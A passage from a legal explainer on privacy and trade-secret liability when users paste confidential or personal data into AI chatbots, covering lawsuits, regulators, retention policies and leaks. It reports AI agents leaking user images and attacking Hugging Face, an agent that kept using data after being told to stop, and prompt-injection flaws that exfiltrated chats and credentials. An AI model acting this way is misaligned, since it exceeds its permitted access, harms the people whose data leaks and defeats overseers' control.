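A user can bring a deception claim even if no outsider was involved. Under California's unfair competition law, she must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive a reasonable consumer, that she relied on them, and that she lost money or property as a result. Subscribers can argue that they paid for more privacy than they got. People with free accounts have to argue that their personal data is property, and judges disagree about whether it is. Private plaintiffs can get refunds and court orders under this law, but not statutory damages.

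On September 16, 2026, two ChatGPT users filed the proposed class action described earlier, over "strangers" reading chats. Two days before, Cox (2026) had reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate the chatbot's answers. Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the user may live.

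The reporting is good evidence that the reviews happen, but not that OpenAI deceived anyone. The company's terms and policies let contractors read chats to improve its models, and a court could find that disclosure sufficient. The plaintiffs can respond that few people know about this. When Cox's publication asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer until after the article appeared, when it pointed to a help page. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not rely on an accurate ingredient list to correct a misleading picture on the front of a package. That case helps the plaintiffs only if they can identify a prominent OpenAI statement that made the chats sound private.

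OpenAI will probably argue first that the two users must go to arbitration individually. Even if OpenAI succeeds, the users may be able to ask a court to order an end to the alleged deception, because the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a contract cannot waive the right to seek such an order for the public's benefit.

In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in Northern California on October 13, 2026, a parent argues on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, that ChatGPT's terms are void for anyone under 18. If so, OpenAI had no permission to train on children's chats and cannot rely on its arbitration clause, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). The parent cites a California statute that prevents minors from making contracts about personal property they do not possess or control. The parent seeks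 restitution and a share of OpenAI's equity, comparing the company to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and should pay for the wine.

No court has ruled on this theory. It could fail because a chat may not be the kind of property the statute covers, and courts have enforced some online terms against teenagers who kept using the service. But if it succeeds, it would remove OpenAI's best defense for a very large number of chats.

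An earlier suit ended without a ruling. In June 2023, plaintiffs accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking personal data, including private information from people's use of ChatGPT, to train their models (Fortune, 2023). They dropped the case within months and gave no reason (ClassAction.org's *Makers of ChatGPT Facing Lawsuit Over Alleged Theft of Consumer Data*).

### US regulators and orders to delete models

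The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It does not have to show that the company meant to mislead them or that anyone lost money. But since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it has had difficulty recovering money in a first case unless the company also broke a specific rule, such as the one protecting children's data online.

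The FTC's most powerful remedy may be an order to delete a model. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had allegedly misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and any model it had developed from them, even in part. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent.

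The 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, most resembles the dispute over ChatGPT's reviewers. The FTC alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used the videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring's terms mentioned "product improvement", but the FTC considered the wording too obscure to count as consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed.

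A provider that trained on chats after users had opted out would be in much the same position as Everalbum. Its costs would be far higher, because a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and the company may have trained newer models on that model's answers. But all three companies agreed to their orders, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete a model. The FTC also does not appear to have obtained such an order for a large language model. It started investigating OpenAI in 2023 and has not announced a result. In December 2025 it withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. This suggests that the FTC is less eager to restrict AI companies than it was.

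State attorneys general have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to Vaughan's *The 42-State Attorneys General Investigation into OpenAI*, a software developer's blog post that cites Bloomberg, a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded records from the company on June 12, including some on how it processes consumer and health data.

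On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT is safe. A secondary accusation is that OpenAI collects and uses children's data without proper consent, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law. These are allegations, and the suits are only weeks old. They contain little about the situation of an adult whose chats a contractor read.

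### Controllers and processors in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any personal data, even if no one intercepted it or lied about it. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data for a controller and must follow the controller's instructions.

For the engineer's personal account, the provider is the controller because it decides to keep her chats, check them for abuse and train on them. It needs a legal basis for each of these purposes and must tell her what they are. If a hospital buys a business account, the hospital is normally the controller of what its staff type, and the provider is its processor. The hospital must justify putting patients' data into the system. The provider must keep the data secure and use it only as the contract allows, although it may still be a controller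 for limited purposes of its own, such as billing.

A processor that breaks the hospital's instructions and uses the data for itself becomes a controller for that use. A provider that trained on a hospital's chats without permission would therefore owe patients all of a controller's duties, and would almost certainly have no legal basis for the training. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that they must show actual damage, which can include distress. The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, but its Supreme Court made mass claims difficult in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case under an older statute, by rejecting a standard payment for everyone whose data Google had allegedly misused.

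Providers that train on chats by default usually claim a "legitimate interest" in doing so. This legal basis requires them to weigh their interest against users' rights and lets users object. In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne accepted this basis in a provisional ruling that refused to stop Meta from training on its adult users' public posts. Training on private chats would be harder to justify, since users never meant anyone else to read them. EU data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that if a company trains a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase the training data or even the model.

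Removing names does not end the duty to inform people. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency had sent the consulting firm Deloitte coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, whom Deloitte could not identify. The Court of Justice held that the agency should have told these people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because the duty depends on what the collector knows. Constantin applies this to OpenAI's contractors, who see no usernames. The comparison is sound, although the case arose under the separate but very similar rules for EU institutions. OpenAI could still argue that its privacy policy already mentions service providers.

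### Italy's fine

Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, after an investigation that began when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio and other media.

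OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The regulator can ask Italy's highest court to review that judgment, but unless it succeeds, the fine is not a precedent for holding a provider liable. The decision is still a useful guide to what a regulator may allege, particularly because the Italian authority thought OpenAI had started training before settling on a legal basis.

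### The Canadian investigation

The most detailed findings about prompts come from a joint Canadian investigation into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results on May 6, 2026. Unlike the American complaints, these are conclusions, which the regulators reached after interviewing OpenAI's staff and examining its evidence.

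The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) treats training on chats more leniently than scraping websites. The regulators considered OpenAI's original scraping too broad to be appropriate. They accepted that training on chats served a legitimate need, and that its benefits were proportional to the remaining risk because OpenAI separated chats from accounts and filtered out some personal details.

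But OpenAI had not obtained valid consent. It argued that users had consented implicitly. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators decided that it needed users' express consent, because its filters were not good enough to keep sensitive information out of training and because users at the time would not have expected training or human review. Quebec's regulator concluded that OpenAI had properly informed people with accounts but not those who used the free website without one. It also held that training should have been off by default.

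OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made changes. It had already retired both models, in July 2024 and April 2025, and had introduced its own filter for personal details. It also agreed to:

- warn people who use ChatGPT without signing in, before their first prompt, that it may review chats and train on them, and advise them not to share sensitive information (within three months);
- give users their data in a more readable form (within six months);
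- report to the regulators every quarter until it has met all its commitments.

The deadlines passed in August and November 2026. The regulators did not announce a fine, and the federal commissioner has no power to impose one.

The regulators disagreed about whether these changes were enough. The federal commissioner considered the matter conditionally resolved, partly because the old models were no longer in use and people now know more about AI. British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI could never obtain the consent their laws require for scraped data. Quebec left its findings on consent and retention unresolved and may take further action. Quebec's default rule matters most to providers because OpenAI still trains on personal accounts unless the user opts out.

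### When a user types in someone else's data

The engineer wrote about her own health, but people also paste in a friend's messages, a patient's test results or a list of customers. Those people have accepted no terms and may never learn that their information was shared.

American wiretap law offers little to someone whose private information a user pastes into a chatbot. Suppose an engineer pastes in an email from her sister about the sister's drinking problem. The Ninth Circuit held in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) that interception has to happen while a message is being transmitted, and this email had already arrived. The sister could sue for intrusion upon seclusion, a privacy claim, but she would need to show that the provider intentionally intruded in a highly offensive way, when it only accepted text from a customer.

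The answer changes if the AI system listens live. In *Otter*, the judge let people sue over recordings of their own speech even though someone else had turned the tool on. Some of them still failed to show that they had reasonably expected privacy in the meetings, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). In the 2013 Gmail ruling, Judge Koh similarly refused to find that people who merely wrote to Gmail users had consented to Google's scanning of their emails. A provider whose assistant reads incoming mail or joins calls therefore faces a greater risk of lawsuits from non-users than one that only receives pasted text. Patients in California have already sued over AI tools that allegedly recorded their medical visits, Farley and Saladrigas report.

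EU law protects the sister more directly. The GDPR does not apply to the engineer if she uses the chatbot for purely personal purposes, but it does apply to the provider. In May 2024, a task force of EU regulators examining ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI should assume people will sooner or later enter personal data, and that it could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its terms prohibited this. The warranty that users have all necessary rights is therefore a weak defense in Europe. The GDPR also generally prohibits processing health data without explicit consent or another specific exception. The sister has not consented, so the provider would need another exception to keep her health information.

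She could ask the provider to erase the information or stop using it, but the provider has to find it first. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it removes personal information from future training, or blocks it from ChatGPT's answers, only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. It probably couldn't verify that for an email that refers to her only as "my sister".

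## What risks come from storing prompts?

Even if the engineer turns off training before she pastes her employer's code, the provider still stores a copy. That copy can leak, and a court can order the provider to hand it over. How long these risks last depends on retention, meaning how long and for what purposes the provider keeps prompts and answers.

### How long providers keep prompts

The table is based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and Google's Gemini Apps Privacy Notice and rules for the Gemini API.

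| Type of data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat, personal account | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Copies that reviewers saw stay for up to three years |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours |
| Chat allowed for training | No fixed period for de-identified copies | Up to five years, de-identified | Up to three years if a reviewer saw it |
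| Chat flagged for abuse | Longer than 30 days if security requires it | Up to two years | Up to three years if a reviewer saw it |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Up to 30 days | 55 days |

Deleting a chat may not delete everything in it. OpenAI's exception for de-identified data could let the company keep a copy of the engineer's code. ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file to the user's Library, where it stays after the chat is deleted. Files in a shared project stay until someone deletes the file or the project.

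Anthropic's five-year period covers chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training. If the engineer allows training in June and then asks another question in a chat from March, the code she pasted in March may become eligible. If she later turns the setting off, Anthropic will leave her earlier chats out of future training, but it does not promise to destroy the de-identified copies immediately. It also keeps chats for five years if users send them as feedback.

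Anthropic keeps flagged chats from both business and personal accounts for up to two years, and their safety classifier scores for up to seven years.

### Why "not trained on" does not mean "not kept"

Besides using prompts for training, providers store them to check for abuse, let users reopen old conversations and comply with the law. A setting that stops training therefore usually does not affect these copies. For example, OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT's temporary chats while they remain temporary, but may still keep a copy for safety.

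According to its developer documentation, OpenAI does not train on API data by default, but it still keeps two kinds of records. Abuse monitoring logs can contain prompts and answers, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. "Application state" is data that a feature needs to work, and how long OpenAI keeps it depends on which part of the API the developer uses. The basic chat service ordinarily stores no application state. The newer Responses service stores answers for at least 30 days by default, and the Conversations service stores them until the customer deletes them. Two developers at the same company could therefore send OpenAI the same code and leave copies that last for very different periods.

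### Zero data retention

OpenAI offers zero data retention, under which it does not store prompts after answering, to API customers that it has approved. Anthropic offers it by agreement. OpenAI's version has several exceptions:

- Some features need storage to work. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs and batches of requests until the customer deletes them.
- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags, so that a person can review it.
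- To answer repeated requests faster, OpenAI may keep encrypted data derived from a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours.
- OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing. It may then keep prompts that its classifiers flag and have people read them.
- If the model sends data to another company's service, that company's retention rules apply.

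The first exception probably matters most to an employer. A company could negotiate zero data retention, tell its staff that OpenAI stores nothing, and still have source code on OpenAI's servers because a developer used the file upload feature. The employer should check which features its software uses as well as its contract.

OpenAI also offers an intermediate arrangement in which it keeps prompts in encrypted logs. Software checks the logs for abuse, and people can read them only if the law requires it.

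### How a court overrode OpenAI's deletion promise

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot had reproduced its articles. It argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

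The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. The order therefore covered data from small companies on the Team plan, although they had business accounts. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team.

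OpenAI published its explanation on June 5, about three weeks after the order. If the engineer had deleted her chat during those weeks, she would have had little reason to suspect that OpenAI was keeping it. One ChatGPT user asked to join the case to protect his privacy and called the order a mass surveillance program. Wang denied his request, reasoning that a private company was only storing its own data for a lawsuit.

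The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The following month, OpenAI announced that it would still keep a limited set of data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The set probably begins in April because chats that users deleted in the weeks before the May order had not yet been permanently deleted. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has destroyed this data.

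A second order required OpenAI to hand over chats. The newspaper had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

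Stein accepted that chats without newspaper content could still be relevant, since they might help show whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls the government secretly records, because the users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. That resembles the reasoning in *Heppner*, the privilege case about Claude. A party usually can't appeal an order about evidence until the final judgment, so the production order probably still stands in December 2026.

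For most users, the loss of privacy was limited because the court had restricted who could see the logs and OpenAI had removed identifying details. The employer has more reason to worry. If the sample included the engineer's chat, the newspaper's lawyers and experts could read the code, and the employer would probably never find out. The code should remain a trade secret, because everyone who received it had to keep it confidential. But more people would have it, on more computers, and the employer would have had no chance to object.

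### Does obeying a court order break the contract?

A provider that follows a court order ordinarily does not breach its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to delete and protect prompts, with exceptions for legal requirements. Even without those exceptions, a US judge would be very unlikely to punish a company for obeying another judge's order.

A provider could still breach its promises by going further than a court order required, for example by training on chats it had preserved for a lawsuit. A business customer's contract may also entitle it to a warning before the provider discloses its data, which would give the customer time to ask the court for protection.

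European law creates a harder conflict. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty. The article still allows transfers on other grounds, so a provider that obeys an American order does not automatically breach the GDPR. OpenAI did not say whether the preservation order violated European law, only that it was complying because it had to follow the law. The exclusion of European chats in 2025 reduced the problem, but no court had to resolve it.

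### What a plaintiff must prove after a leak

Suppose the code leaks instead. The engineer or her employer could try several claims, and each requires a different kind of harm.

A negligence claim requires proof that the provider's failure to take reasonable care caused a loss. California courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship, and the employer and the provider may have had no relationship. The state's trade secret law may also bar the claim if it is based on the taking of the code. A patient whose diagnosis leaked would have a stronger claim because she could allege emotional distress, although California law limits those claims too.

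A user who sues for breach of contract must identify a broken promise and a resulting loss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms offer little help, because they don't promise security and they cap damages. A business customer can rely on the provider's duty of confidentiality, though its damages are capped too.

Breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has obtained their personal information without permission. California's law covers specific combinations, such as a name with a Social Security number or medical information, and since January 2026 it has generally required notice within 30 days. People can sue over a late notice, but they must show that the delay itself injured them. Source code is not personal information, so this law would not require the provider to tell an employer that its code had been stolen.

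Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, people whose information falls into similar categories can each recover roughly $100 to $800 without proving a loss if a company's poor security led to the theft or disclosure.

In federal court, the plaintiff must also show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly labeled people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court allowed damages claims by those whose reports had gone to businesses. It rejected the claims of 6,332 others because nobody outside the company had seen the false label. By that reasoning, a user whose chat was exposed but never opened may be unable to recover damages.

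A lawsuit over a breach at Mixpanel, which analyzed web traffic for OpenAI, shows how plaintiffs try to meet this requirement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that Jon Woodard, a Californian, filed a proposed class action against both companies in December 2025, after hackers obtained users' names, email addresses and approximate locations. Woodard alleged negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment, and claimed that users now face a lifetime risk of identity theft (Top Class Actions, 2025). This claim of harm is fairly weak because many people already share such information widely. OpenAI says that the breach happened in Mixpanel's systems and exposed no chats or API requests. A plaintiff whose conversations leaked would have a more convincing claim of injury.

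### OpenAI's agents post users' images

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The agents had sent data from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). OpenAI found the leak during a review of its agents' behavior, which it began after the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

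The images came from accounts whose owners had not opted out of training. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already removed account details and run a filter to remove names and contact information. The image links were not publicly listed, but presumably anyone with a link could open it. OpenAI called the leak "not an appropriate use of this data" and worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images, and was still trying to remove the rest at the time. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that OpenAI has since notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models, but those notices went to organizations whose websites and services the agents had affected.

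The users probably received no individual notice, because OpenAI says it cannot link the images to accounts. The company also declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents posted them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a reprint of a Reuters report. De-identification protected the users by making the images hard for a stranger to trace, but it also made it nearly impossible for the users to learn that they had a claim.

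A user who recognized her own image would have a reasonable argument for negligence, because OpenAI had given internet-connected agents access to user data and conceded that the result was inappropriate. A 2025 California law would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted on their own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Harm would be difficult to prove, because she would have to show that somebody had seen the image or that she had suffered in some other way.

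She could also sue for breach of contract, since permission to train on an image may not include permission to publish it. But if she had a free account, OpenAI's consumer terms would limit her recovery to $100. If each image came from a different free user, all 53 users together could recover at most $5,300.

Whether California's notification law applied depends on what the images showed. A photograph of a driver's license, for example, would count as personal information if the name and number were legible. OpenAI's inability to identify the users would not remove any duty to notify them, because a company that lacks people's contact details can give notice through its website and the media.

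As of December 2026, no one appears to have sued over the leaked images. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in California Superior Court on September 29. The group alleges unfair competition and violations of the state's computer access law, and it seeks a court order restricting how OpenAI develops agents. California's attorney general, who had opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, served OpenAI with a subpoena around the beginning of October. He does not need to find an injured user to continue, and his office could examine the image leak in the same investigation.

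Oreskovic (2026) notes in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's training data. Code from personal accounts could have leaked the same way, and would have been more useful to a stranger than the images. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the AI research organization Transluce, told Mills that a business user's agent could plausibly reveal sensitive information while carrying out an instruction.

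### Shared chats in search engines

In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created a link to share a chat and then ticked a box that made the chat "discoverable". OpenAI removed the option within days, conceding that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and worked with search engines to take the pages down. By then, other people had copied many of the chats. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok users who pressed the share button got no warning that strangers might find the page.

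The difference between the two designs affects the legal claims. A ChatGPT user chose to make the chat discoverable, so OpenAI could argue that she consented. A Grok user could argue that xAI was negligent, or that it misled her by offering a share button without explaining what it did. She would still have to show harm, for example that an employer had read about her illness. Breach notification laws would rarely apply, because the users created the public pages themselves.

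A shared chat that contains an employer's code could harm the employer much more than the engineer. Once a search engine indexes the page, competitors may find it, and the code could lose its legal protection if enough of them do. The employer could sue the provider, but Section 230 would probably block the claim, so quick removal would help the employer more than a lawsuit.

### Security flaws that nobody is known to have exploited

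In March 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in the part of ChatGPT that runs code. CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could make the system send chat messages and uploaded files to an outside server without asking or warning the user. A malicious custom chatbot built on ChatGPT could have done the same. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and no one has reported an attack that used it.

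The same report describes a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An attacker could hide commands in the name of a branch, which is a separate version of a project's code, and steal the digital key that Codex used to open the project. This could have exposed a company's private code even if nobody had pasted any of it into a chat. OpenAI fixed that flaw as well. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that an earlier flaw, which OpenAI fixed in September 2025, could have let attackers take data from Gmail accounts connected to ChatGPT.

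A plaintiff would have trouble suing over any of these flaws. A flaw might be evidence of carelessness, but a negligence claim requires a loss, and a flaw that nobody exploited has not caused one. Breach notification laws generally apply only when someone has obtained the data. A business customer might argue that OpenAI broke its promise to protect the customer's confidential information, but would struggle to prove damages without a leak.

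A developer's legal position changes if data leaks. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats, along with payment details of some subscribers. Companies subject to the GDPR usually have to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI partly for failing to report this one, but the court in Rome later annulled the fine.

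### How long should a provider keep prompts?

Deleting prompts early is usually best for the owner of a secret because it reduces what a provider can leak or hand over. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had not stored their prompts. OpenAI's agents could not have posted the 53 images if the company had deleted them instead of keeping them for training.

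Longer retention can also help providers detect misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack may spread the work over weeks and several accounts, and a provider that deletes everything after a day would have difficulty linking the activity. This is presumably why Anthropic keeps flagged chats for two years, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for a similar reason.

A provider may also need the records to defend itself. If the employer discovers the paste three months after the engineer deleted her chat, the chat would be gone under OpenAI's usual schedule. That would make it hard for the employer to prove what the provider received, but also for the provider to prove that the code was never there or that it resembled a published program. US courts generally do not punish a company for deleting data under a routine schedule before it has reason to expect a lawsuit. Once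 the employer's notice letter arrives, the provider has to preserve whatever remains.

A provider can avoid part of this conflict by keeping records about a chat longer than the chat itself, as Anthropic does with its safety scores. The employer could answer most of its questions from a log of opt-outs, human reviews and training decisions, and the log would expose no code if it were stolen.

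## What is the person who typed the secret liable for?

The engineer is easier to sue successfully than the provider. She had promised her employer to keep its code secret, she knew what the code was, and she chose to paste it. To win against her, the employer may need little more than her employment contract and a copy of the chat, whereas to win against the provider it would have to prove what a large company knew and did, mostly from records it cannot see.

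xAI's lawsuits illustrate the difference. Its case against OpenAI failed in June 2026 because xAI could not plausibly allege what OpenAI knew. It had sued Xuechen Li, the engineer OpenAI was recruiting, separately in August 2025. In that complaint, xAI said Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he stole its secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li was allegedly taking secrets to a rival. Most people who paste a file into a chatbot are trying to get their work done, and that affects how much they are likely to owe.

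### Employees

The simplest claim against the engineer is breach of contract. Her employer has to show that she agreed to keep its information confidential and then shared it, but it does not have to prove that the code was a trade secret. Even if she never signed an agreement, US law generally forbids employees to disclose their employer's confidential information.

The employer could also sue her for misappropriation, because she knew she had a duty to protect the code and shared it without permission. Her best defense is implied consent. If her manager used the same chatbot for the same purpose and the team discussed it openly, a jury could find that the employer had agreed.

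The employer would then have to prove a loss. If the code is still secret, the employer may have lost little beyond the time it spent investigating. If pasting the code destroyed the secret, the engineer could be liable for the code's whole value, but the employer would have no secret left to enforce against the provider.

Extra damages are unlikely because they require willful and malicious misappropriation. The DTSA also lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to a lawyer or the government to report a suspected violation of law. Quinn Emanuel notes that an employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee if its agreements omit the required notice of this right. The right would probably not cover someone who asks a public chatbot whether her employer is breaking the law, since a chatbot is neither a lawyer nor an official.

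Criminal charges are even less likely, because the main federal law against trade secret theft requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and the engineer was fixing the owner's product.

In practice, the usual penalty is discipline or dismissal, and most American employers can dismiss staff without proving that they broke a rule. Samsung threatened this in 2023. Three employees in its semiconductor business had given ChatGPT company material, CIO Dive reports. One entered faulty source code, another code for identifying defective equipment, and the third a transcript of a meeting to get minutes. The leaks came within 20 days of Samsung lifting an earlier ban on ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*, so the employees had not defied a ban.

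Samsung first limited prompts to 1,024 bytes, about a thousand characters, and said it would investigate those involved and discipline them if necessary. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that the company banned AI chatbots in May and warned that violations could lead to dismissal. Samsung soon described the ban as temporary. It does not appear to have announced whether it punished the three employees. Suing them would have been awkward, because the company had just told them they could use the tool.

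In June 2026 Samsung ended the ban for its consumer device division, letting staff use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). The chip division, where the leaks happened, had not yet set a date for doing the same.

Employers have more reason to sue someone who has left. West Technology Group fired a salesman, Karl Sundstrom, on February 1, 2024. Four days later the AI transcription service Otter tried to join a sales call under his name. West and another company, CX360, say this is how they discovered he had been recording confidential meetings, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Mind Your Audience* (2024). They sued him in federal court in Connecticut under the DTSA and for breach of contract, but did not sue Otter.

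They also alleged that he had forwarded more than 200 confidential messages to his personal email address, according to Law360's *West Technology Group, LLC et al v. Sundstrom*. That month a judge ordered him to return any internal documents he still had and to swear that he had kept nothing. The parties settled in November 2024 and jointly asked for a permanent injunction. No court decided whether recording a meeting with an AI tool was itself misappropriation, and the forwarded emails alone might have led to a lawsuit.

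### Chats as evidence against the user

In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, filed a complaint in New York state court about a former senior engineer. It alleges that he used a Claude account that Dorsia paid for to plan his move to Rumor, a rival startup. It also alleges that Claude warned him he would be "toast" if he brought Dorsia's confidential information with him, and that he ignored the warning, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. No court has tested these allegations.

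If the chats are genuine, they could damage the engineer's defense, because someone who has read a warning cannot easily argue that he thought his conduct was allowed. He could answer that a chatbot's opinion is not legal advice and that planning to leave does not prove he took anything. He would have trouble keeping the chats out of court because they were on his employer's account and Judge Rakoff's ruling in *Heppner* suggests that attorney-client privilege would not cover them.

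A personal account gives our engineer more protection, because her employer cannot simply open it. If the employer sues, though, she will generally have to hand over any relevant chats. Quinn Emanuel advises employers to review their own logs before an employee knows about the investigation, and to demand that the AI provider preserve its records before she can delete her account. It suggests looking for signs of willfulness, such as asking questions unrelated to her job, using a personal device to avoid monitoring, or exporting the chatbot's stored memory of her work shortly before resigning. The same records could help an honest employee, because a chat that starts with a bug and ends with the fix is good evidence that she was doing her job.

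Users may also have to answer for what their AI agents do. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a marketing agency accused Brown, a former employee, of using its secrets to build a competitor. A federal court in Northern California temporarily barred him from using any AI agent that had worked with the agency's information. Brown said he had told his agent to stop, but it kept running and using the data. On July 28, 2026, a magistrate judge found that he had violated the order and wrote that his distinction between his own acts and the agent's "rings hollow", according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The judge was enforcing a court order and did not decide whether Brown had misappropriated anything. Still, an engineer whose coding agent sends a provider forty files she never mentioned probably can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

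### Lawyers and health workers

Lawyers owe their clients a duty of confidentiality that a regulator can enforce even if the client has lost nothing. The UK Upper Tribunal commented on ChatGPT in 2026 after a solicitor admitted putting client documents into it. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, Judge Fiona Lindsley said that lawyers who do this would have to report themselves to their regulator and should be advised to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority. Law Gazette quotes a slightly weaker statement about the regulator, that such conduct "might itself warrant referral".

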